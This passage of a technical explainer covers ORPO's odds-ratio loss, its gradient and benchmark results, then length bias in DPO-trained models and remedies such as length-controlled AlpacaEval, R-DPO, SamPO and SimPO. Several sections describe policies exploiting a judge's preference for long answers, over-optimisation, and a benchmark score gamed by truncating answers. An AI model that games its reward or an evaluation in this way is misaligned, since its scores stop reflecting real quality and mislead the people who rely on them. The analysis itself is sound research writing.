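$$P(y\mid x)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{m}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/m}$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. A three-token reply with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.08 as a whole and a length-normalised probability of 0.43. ORPO then converts this number to odds and compares the odds of the two responses:

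$$\text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The SFT term, $-\log P(y_w\mid x)$, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. The odds-ratio term is $-\log\sigma$ of the log odds ratio, and it falls as the odds of the preferred response rise relative to those of the rejected one. Hong and colleagues set the weight of this second term, $\lambda$, to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral.

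The odds-ratio term has the same form as the DPO loss, with log odds in place of the implicit reward. DPO's implicit reward is derived from the RLHF objective, but ORPO's log odds have no such derivation, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. ORPO therefore has no counterpart to the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, and the evidence for it is experimental.

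DPO's loss depends on how a pair's probabilities have changed since training began, while ORPO's odds-ratio term depends on their current values. The ORPO term is below 0.693 exactly when the preferred response has the higher length-normalised probability.

### Why the normalisation matters

Without normalisation, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. A 200-token response at 0.5 per token has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and its odds match that number to about 60 digits, so the odds ratio of two such responses is practically equal to their probability ratio. With normalisation, the 200-token response has a probability of 0.5 and odds of 1.

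Normalisation also keeps the comparison on a usable scale. Take two 200-token responses with length-normalised probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Without normalisation, their log-probabilities differ by 57.5, where the log-sigmoid is so flat that the pair would have almost no effect on training. Differences in length would also distort the comparison, since at 0.4 per token a 200-token response has a log-probability 92 units below that of a 100-token response. DPO removes most of this difference by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, but ORPO has no reference model.

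Length normalisation means that $P$ is no longer a true probability, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note. In a language of two words, each with a probability of 0.5 at every step, there are four possible two-word responses, and the model writes each of them a quarter of the time. Each has a length-normalised probability of 0.5, so the four values add up to 2 instead of 1. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ to mean that the model is $k$ times as likely to generate a response as not to. Here the odds are 1, but the model is three times as likely to write something else. The odds are better understood as a score that rises with the typical token probability.

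### One pair, worked through

In this example, both responses start with a length-normalised probability of 0.30, and training might move them to either of two places.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Odds ratio | SFT term | Odds-ratio term | Loss, lambda 0.1 | Loss, lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 1.273 | 1.897 |
| Preferred up | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.56 | 0.916 | 0.496 | 0.966 | 1.413 |
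| Both down | 0.25 | 0.176 | 1.56 | 1.386 | 0.496 | 1.436 | 1.883 |

When the preferred response rises to 0.40, its odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. The rejected response has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, so the odds ratio is 1.56. The sigmoid of its logarithm is 1.56/2.56 = 0.61, and −log 0.61 is about 0.50.

If both responses become less likely, the odds ratio can still reach 1.56. DPO's loss was the same for the corresponding two outcomes, but ORPO's differs because the SFT term rises whenever the preferred response becomes less likely. With lambda at 0.1, the total loss in the last row is well above its starting value, so training does not favour that outcome. With lambda at 1, the total is slightly below its starting value. The SFT term therefore protects the preferred response only if lambda is small enough.

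As pseudocode, the algorithm is even shorter than DPO's:

```
policy = trainable copy of the pretrained model

for each batch of preference pairs (x, y_w, y_l):
    for each pair:
        a = mean over tokens of log policy(token), for y_w
        b = mean over tokens of log policy(token), for y_l
        log_odds_ratio = (a - log(1 - exp(a))) - (b - log(1 - exp(b)))
        loss = -a - lambda * log(sigmoid(log_odds_ratio))
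    average the losses
    update the policy by gradient descent
```

In Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, an implementation in an open-source training library, the setting for lambda is named "beta" and defaults to 0.1. The name can mislead people who switch from DPO, because a larger beta strengthens the preference term here, whereas in DPO it keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### The gradient

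To see how the odds-ratio term changes the policy, start with the log odds of one response, $\log P-\log(1-P)$. Since $\nabla\log(1-P)=-\frac{P}{1-P}\nabla\log P$, the gradient of the log odds is

$$\nabla\log\text{odds}=\Big(1+\frac{P}{1-P}\Big)\nabla\log P=\frac{\nabla\log P}{1-P}$$

Write OR for the odds ratio. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and for $z=\log\text{OR}$ this equals $-1/(1+\text{OR})$. Multiplying the two pieces gives

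$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}=-\frac{1}{1+\text{OR}}\Big[\frac{\nabla\log P(y_w\mid x)}{1-P(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\nabla\log P(y_l\mid x)}{1-P(y_l\mid x)}\Big]$$

The gradient formula in the paper (equation 8 of the March 2024 preprint) is missing a minus sign. The error begins in the appendix, where Hong and colleagues differentiate $\log\sigma$ although their loss is $-\log\sigma$. Used as written, the formula would make gradient descent lower the probability of the preferred response and raise that of the rejected one. The error almost certainly did not affect the experiments, because training software derives the gradient from the loss automatically.

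The factor $1/(1-P)$ amplifies the gradient more when $P$ is high, rising from 1.1 at $P=0.1$ to 10 at $P=0.9$. The preprint also gets this wrong, saying that the factor amplifies the gradient when $P$ is low. In the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, Hong and colleagues changed "low" to "high" but did not change the sign.

Even with the correction, this amplification is small in practice. In Hong and colleagues' plots of ORPO and SFT training, the average log-probability per token is mostly between −2.5 and −0.9, which corresponds to a $P$ between 0.08 and 0.41 and an amplification factor between 1.1 and 1.7.

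The weight $1/(1+\text{OR})$ serves the same purpose as the weight in DPO. DPO starts every pair at a weight of 0.5, but ORPO gives more weight from the first step to pairs the pretrained model ranks wrongly.

For the pair at 0.40 and 0.30, the weight is 0.39. Multiplying this by $1/(1-P)$ for each response shows that the odds-ratio term raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a strength of 0.65 and lowers that of the rejected response with a strength of 0.56. The SFT term adds 1 to the upward push. With lambda at 0.1, the setting Hong and colleagues chose for Mistral, the totals are 1.07 upwards and 0.06 downwards, a ratio of 19 to 1, so ORPO is mostly SFT. With lambda at 1, the ratio is 3 to 1.

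### How strong should the penalty be?

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with lambda at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses stayed close together. The preferred response became more likely, but the rejected one did not become less likely. At 0.5, the probability of the preferred response rose and that of the rejected one fell. At 1, both probabilities fell while the gap between them widened, which matches the arithmetic in the worked example.

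These results fit poorly with the motivation for ORPO, which was to stop SFT from making rejected responses more likely. The team's highest-scoring models used the lowest of the three lambda settings, where the penalty had the least effect. A separate run of OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, with lambda at 1, came closer to the intended behaviour. The log-probability of rejected responses fell, and Hong and colleagues describe that of preferred responses as on a par with SFT. This is hard to confirm from their plots, because the axis runs from −2.5 to −2.2 for SFT and from −1.8 to −0.9 for ORPO.

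Lambda also affected which tasks the model did well. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4, the Mistral model with lambda at 1 scored lower than the one with lambda at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning. It scored higher on roleplay, the humanities and science, where questions less often have one correct answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that a strong contrast makes the model adapt too closely to the preferred responses in the training data, which graders like in open-ended answers but which does not help with arithmetic. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one model at each setting. It also does not cover variety. In a separate test, they found that ORPO's answers to the same prompt resembled one another more than DPO's did.

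### Odds ratio or probability ratio?

ORPO compares the two responses by their odds ratio instead of the simpler probability ratio, $P(y_w\mid x)/P(y_l\mid x)$, which Hong and colleagues argue would suppress rejected responses too strongly. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and calculated the log odds ratio and the log probability ratio for each pair. They multiplied the log probability ratio by a beta of 1 or 0.2, since methods like DPO use a similar multiplier. The log odds ratios were more widely spread than the log probability ratios, which bunched around zero.

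Training lowers the loss by making the ratio large. If a measure's values cluster around zero, the two probabilities must be further apart to reach the same value. Hong and colleagues argue that forcing them too far apart is dangerous during SFT, when the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text it should write, because pushing down the tokens of rejected responses too hard could lead to degenerate text.

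This argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on $P$. The table shows how far the rejected response's probability must fall for the logarithm of each ratio to reach 2, which brings the loss down to 0.127.

| Preferred response | Rejected response, probability ratio (beta 1) | Rejected response, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
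| 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.549 |

At 0.9 the odds ratio is far gentler, but at 0.1 the two hardly differ. Half of the random numbers in the simulation were above 0.5, while the values in training were mostly below 0.41, so the simulation exaggerates the odds ratio's advantage.

The choice of beta has a much larger effect. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and beta is 0.2, the probability of the rejected response would have to fall to about 0.00002 to reach the same loss. Comparing the odds ratio with a probability ratio that uses a small beta therefore mainly tests the effect of beta.

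Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, make the connection explicit. They show that if the preferred response is slightly ahead, ORPO's odds-ratio term is close to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1-P(y_l\mid x)}\log\frac{P(y_w\mid x)}{P(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

This approximation is DPO with length-normalised probabilities, no reference model and a beta of $1/(1-P(y_l\mid x))$, which varies by pair. For the pair with probabilities 0.40 and 0.30, it gives 0.41 inside the sigmoid, while the exact log odds ratio is 0.44. Over the usual range of $P$, this beta lies between 1.1 and 1.7, so a probability ratio with a fixed beta a little above 1 should behave much like the odds ratio.

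Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios directly by training a model on UltraFeedback with each, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, or $P$ under 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. If they scaled the probability ratio by a beta well below 1, that alone could explain the difference. Even with beta at 1, the probability ratio would push down an already unlikely rejected response up to 1.7 times as hard as the odds ratio when the preferred response has a $P$ of 0.4. The odds ratio was evidently a safe choice in their setting, but probably not an essential one. Gorbatovski and colleagues later compared it with DPO's ratio under equal conditions and found the choice to be of secondary importance.

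### What ORPO saves

ORPO keeps only one model in memory and needs two forward passes for each pair of responses. DPO needs four because it runs both the policy and the reference model on each response. ORPO also skips the separate SFT stage.

Hong and colleagues timed DPO and ORPO by training Mistral 7B for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraFeedback with two A100 GPUs. DPO took 12.6 hours and ORPO took 5.5, a reduction of 56 per cent. The DPO time does not include the SFT stage it needs beforehand.

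Fewer forward passes can explain only part of this. A backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, and both methods need two backward passes per pair. DPO therefore uses as much compute per pair as about 8 forward passes, and ORPO as much as about 6, a saving of 25 per cent. Most of the remaining saving probably came from memory, because without the reference model each GPU could process four pairs at a time instead of one.

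DPO users can get much of this advantage by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. The comparison also covers only one epoch. For Phi-2, Llama-2 and the OPT models, Hong and colleagues trained ORPO for ten epochs and DPO for three, each time keeping the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The extra epochs could eliminate ORPO's advantage in total training time. The Mistral models needed only one epoch.

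### Results on small models

The most controlled comparison used three sizes of OPT model, two datasets and four training methods. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same preference data, scored responses sampled at a temperature of 1. The table shows ORPO's win rate (%) against each of the other methods.

| Model | Dataset | Against SFT | Against PPO | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
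| OPT-125M | HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 66.1 | 41.7 |
| OPT-350M | HH-RLHF | 82.7 | 79.4 | 49.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | HH-RLHF | 78.0 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| OPT-125M | UltraFeedback | 73.2 | 71.4 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 85.8 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | UltraFeedback | 69.4 | 65.7 | 57.8 |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison. Against DPO, it lost at the smallest model size, roughly tied at the middle size and won at the largest. On HH-RLHF, its win rate against DPO rose from 41.7 per cent at the smallest size to 70.9 per cent at the largest. Hong and colleagues present this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with model size.

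ORPO's growing lead over DPO in the same table may instead reflect a weakening DPO baseline. On HH-RLHF, ORPO's win rate against SFT fell from 84 to 78 per cent as the models grew. If ORPO gained on DPO while losing ground to SFT, then DPO's improvement over SFT must have shrunk, at least roughly. The team used the same beta (0.1) and learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶) for DPO at every size, and those settings may have suited the largest model badly. Three sizes, all far smaller than the models people use for chat, are too few to separate a trend from a poorly tuned baseline.

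### Results on larger models

For larger models, the main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4.

| Base model | Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 Chat, with RLHF | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | Llama-2 Chat, with RLHF | 7.70 |
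| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO | 9.44 |
| Mistral (7B) | Zephyr-β, with SFT and DPO | 10.99 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO | 11.33 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO, cleaned data | 12.20 |

These are good scores for a single training stage on about 61,000 preference pairs. Zephyr-β had a separate SFT stage with 200,000 conversations before its DPO training. The results show that ORPO can turn a pretrained model into a competent assistant with relatively little training, but they are weaker evidence that its loss is better than DPO's.

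Phi-2 is the only model in the table whose DPO baseline Hong and colleagues trained themselves. Its SFT version scored 0.11 per cent, equivalent to about one win in 805 prompts, and DPO raised that to about six wins. The SFT stage lasted one epoch, while ORPO trained on the same preferred responses for up to ten, so part of ORPO's lead may come from the extra fine-tuning.

Hong and colleagues also tried to train a DPO baseline for Llama-2, with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, but its outputs could not be evaluated. They take this as support for ORPO, which learned from the same data without difficulty. However, the SFT model's outputs were already unusable before DPO began, so DPO cannot have been the original cause. The DPO learning rate was also five times the default of Rafailov and colleagues. The comparison with Llama-2 Chat can't replace the missing baseline, because Meta trained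 that model on different data and with a different method.

With Mistral, ORPO was compared with Zephyr-β, a DPO model that another team had trained successfully, and ORPO's lead almost vanished. On the standard UltraFeedback data, ORPO was 0.34 points ahead, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Training on the cleaned data widened the lead to 1.21 points, which could still be due to chance. On MT-Bench, the better ORPO model scored 7.32 and Zephyr-β scored 7.33. Zephyr-β did slightly better on the exam questions in ARC and MMLU, and ORPO did slightly better on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande.

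All of these judgements of quality came from GPT-4 or a reward model, not from people, and such judges can favour longer replies. KAIST AI, where Hong and colleagues work, also reports a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 14.7 per cent for the Mistral model trained on cleaned data. This is higher than the unadjusted 12.20 per cent, so long replies do not appear to have inflated the model's result. The model may even have lost some comparisons because GPT-4's replies were longer. When a prompt asked for a brief description of the children's book *Matilda*, the model wrote one paragraph and GPT-4 wrote four, and the judge preferred GPT-4's.

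## From March 2024: why trained models write longer answers

Judges often favour long answers, as one did when it preferred GPT-4's four paragraphs on *Matilda* to a single paragraph. Models trained on judges' preferences write longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this effect in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the Anthropic conversations and Reddit summaries from the original DPO experiments, and sampled 256 answers from each model.

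In the conversations, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens, 5 per cent more than the 75.7 of rejected ones. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens, 8 per cent more than the 35.2 of rejected ones. Imitating the preferred responses would have added only a few tokens, but models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and the answers were longest at the smallest beta.

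### Where the extra length comes from

Trained models write longer answers partly because the preference labels favour them. That preference can be reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful material, but the link between length and preference can be suspiciously close. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates judged by GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. Biased labels affect every method that learns from them, including RLHF.

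DPO has a further problem, which Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, traced to the implicit reward. It is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Take a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, with beta at 0.1. If training makes every token in both responses 1 per cent more probable, the implicit rewards are about 0.2 and 0.1. The margin has grown by 0.1, although the model has learned nothing about what makes one response better. If the preferred response is the shorter one, the same change produces a margin of −0.1.

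Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred responses and underestimates that of short ones. This holds only while tokens are gaining probability. If every token becomes 1 per cent less probable, the errors reverse. A large reward margin between the two responses reduces a pair's weight in the gradient, so an overestimated reward does not by itself make a pair more influential. However, a longer response adds more terms to the gradient, and in most datasets the preferred response is more often the longer one.

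Lu and colleagues tested the effect by training Tulu 2 13B, an open SFT model, separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The preferred response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. The model averaged 49.7 per cent on five benchmarks before DPO, 51.0 after DPO on the first set and 40.6 after DPO on the second. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the model trained on the second set scored 6 per cent, down from 37. A general fall in token probabilities would widen the margin on pairs whose preferred response is shorter, which could explain the drop.

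Neither cause fully explains why answers become so much longer than those in the training data, so Park and colleagues examined how the implicit reward depends on length. They found little or no correlation in responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward among answers the trained policy wrote. They concluded that the policy extrapolates a slight preference for length far beyond the lengths it trained on.

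*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended this test to Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model and checkpoint, the team sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ the part that length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. It also explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model. The team's hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature that predicts preferences. This concerns the share of the reward that length explains: the answers themselves still grew most when beta was small.

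Some of this correlation is unavoidable. When the policy samples text from its own probabilities, the expected log ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The sum therefore tends to rise with length in any policy that has moved away from the reference model, even if it hasn't learned to prefer long answers. This does not obviously explain why the correlation was stronger in policies that had moved less, but the 30 to 46 per cent figure probably overstates how much the policies learned to prefer length from DPO.

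### Length-controlled win rates

If the judge also favours length, a longer answer can raise a model's score without being better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by changing only the model's instructions. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers in 64.3 per cent of comparisons when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and in 22.9 per cent when told to be concise.

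Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, $\theta$, represents the model's general quality relative to the baseline. The second represents the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation and passed through tanh, which levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the 805 prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

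With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9 per cent under one instruction and 51.6 per cent under the other. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). In AlpacaEval's ranking, a DPO-trained Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters per answer fell eight places, and the June 2023 GPT-4, which averaged 1,140, rose twenty.

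Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. That is reasonable for a factual question, but less so for a story, where the length may be part of what the reader asked for. They also found that the score can be gamed. They raised GPT-4's score from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent by cutting its answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. A safeguard in the final version reduced the gamed score to 12.2 per cent.

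### Adding a length penalty to DPO

Park and colleagues changed the training instead of the evaluation. They subtracted $\alpha$ for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

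and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

In the difference between two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels but the lengths remain. The resulting loss, usually known as R-DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because it attributes part of the judge's preference to length. This leaves less for the policy to learn when the preferred response is longer.

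Suppose alpha is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, so the length term is 1. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so the pair's gradient weight is σ(−1) = 0.27, compared with 0.5 in DPO. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. For the loss to fall to 0.127, the preferred response's implicit reward must exceed the rejected one's by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second. The average gap in the conversations is about 4 tokens, which hardly changes the weight (0.49), so the method's effect comes mainly from pairs with large gaps.

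The penalty can be severe because its effect on the best policy depends on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 100 extra tokens make a response 22,000 times less likely than it would be without the penalty.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO's answers were much closer in length to the SFT model's. Win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose slightly on the conversations and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. R-DPO with a small beta wrote answers about as long as those of DPO with a beta of 0.5, and its win rates were nearly 20 per cent higher on the conversations and 15 per cent higher on the summaries. These runs differ in beta as well as in the penalty, so the gain is not due to the penalty alone. The penalty allowed the trained model to move further from the reference model without writing longer answers.

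The experiments also suggest why DPO's win rate on dialogue peaked so early in the original study. In the first tenth of an epoch, DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. R-DPO's win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues think that DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's bias towards longer answers and then learned little else. Length cannot be the full explanation, because later experiments found that R-DPO also suffers from over-optimisation.

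### Changing how tokens count

Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, removes the advantage of having more tokens. If one response has 200 tokens and the other has 100, SamPO picks 100 tokens at random from the longer one and sums only their log ratios. A 1 per cent rise in every token's probability then adds the same amount to both implicit rewards and leaves the margin at zero. SamPO training on the pairs with shorter preferred responses, which had earlier damaged Tulu 2, left the model's average benchmark score unchanged at 49.7 per cent.

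Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use an average instead of a sum and drop the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

The average log-probability is the logarithm of ORPO's length-normalised probability. The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.3 and 1.6 in their main experiments.

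Lu and colleagues compared these methods by training two models on UltraFeedback. The table shows the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and the average length of their answers in tokens.

| Training | Tulu 2 13B, tokens | Win rate (%) | Llama 3 8B Instruct, tokens | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
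| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |

SamPO had the highest win rates, but on Tulu 2 it removed only about a third of the length that DPO had added. On the Reddit summaries its answers were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. SimPO's replies on the Anthropic conversations were too short, averaging 15 tokens. In one case it replied "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred reply promised to provide some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's replies to the SFT model's 79 per cent of the time, so judges do not always favour length.

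Lu and colleagues also had people rate a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as acceptable or incorrect. In role-play, the most open-ended of the three tasks, 59.1 per cent of the SFT model's answers were acceptable, compared with 57.4 per cent after DPO and 63.6 per cent after SamPO.

Meng and colleagues' own results are more favourable to SimPO. Its length-controlled win rates were 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points above DPO's in four settings, but its answers were longer than DPO's in three of them, by up to 26 per cent. They say SimPO exploits length very little, citing as part of their evidence that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. However, in the setting where its answers were longest, its length-controlled win rate was lower, at 32.1 per cent compared with 34.8 per cent raw.

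Removing length normalisation from SimPO lowered its length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent in one setting and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent in another, and led to long, repetitive text. Adding length normalisation to DPO raised the win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent on data where preferred responses tended to be longer, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent where preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths.

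### ORPO's answers are about as long as DPO's

The same experiments provide some of the best evidence on ORPO. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods. The "Base" models had been trained only on a public SFT dataset, while the "Instruct" models were finished assistants that generated their own preference pairs. The table shows average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, in characters.

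| Model | Before | DPO | ORPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,475 | 1,335 | 1,868 |
| Mistral Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,022 | 1,784 | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,628 | 1,529 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,888 | 1,854 | 1,825 |

ORPO increased response length by 61 per cent on Mistral Base and 50 per cent on Llama 3 Base, almost the same as DPO did. Its length normalisation removes the direct advantage of extra tokens, but the preference labels are still biased towards longer responses, and the SFT term also raises the probability of long preferred responses.

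The starting model and the data evidently matter more than the choice between these two losses. Llama 3 Instruct already wrote long answers, and every method in the table shortened them slightly. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the model's preference pairs with a stronger reward model, DPO's answers grew from 1,883 to 2,000 characters and ORPO's shrank from 1,888 to 1,803.

### Length bias in 2025 and 2026

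Newer judges vary in whether they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's preference for brevity is uncertain because its score reflects a net difference of only six pairs. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer responses, and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

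Training on a judge's preferences can make a model wordier even if padding doesn't affect the judge's choices. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's judgements wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a rule that always preferred the larger model's response. Longer answers in natural data often have more content, and GPT-4o may have preferred them for that reason.

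Preference data can have a length bias even without a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studied pairs whose two responses came from different models, and found that length was the most prominent superficial difference between them. In the Qwen and Gemma pairs, length was a trivial shortcut for telling preferred from rejected responses. A length-normalised loss reduced the problem.

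Developers of open models now often correct for length during training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used length-normalised DPO on several of these models, with a beta of 5. Because the loss divides by length, this is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.025 for a 200-token response. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that length control during DPO made the model's answers substantially shorter and lowered its benchmark scores at that stage, but the model with length control performed better after subsequent reinforcement learning.

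No older remedy works reliably across datasets. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied R-DPO over repeated rounds of training, which shortened answers only from 1,709 to 1,613 characters. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used human-labelled pairs and models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, R-DPO removed 77 to 89 per cent of the length that DPO had added, but it overcorrected so that the policy came to favour the shorter response in each pair. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at both sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the order of the methods by judge's score matched their order by length, so the scores could not be used to tell which method produced the best answers.

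Suppressing length can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a length penalty, using reinforcement learning, not DPO. As they strengthened the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The model also expressed more confidence in its answers. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. They also reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference learning, including R-DPO, and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

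## From late 2023: over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation comes from errors in the reward model: the policy learns to produce responses that score highly but are not good. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but in the original experiments its win rate on dialogue peaked early and then slipped. In October 2023, a group at Google DeepMind described a flaw in the DPO loss that could cause over-optimisation.

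### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) considered a pair in which everyone prefers the same response. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of judges who prefer it. This factor grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so if everyone agrees, the best policy never produces the rejected response, even with a large $\beta$, which should keep the policy close to the reference model.

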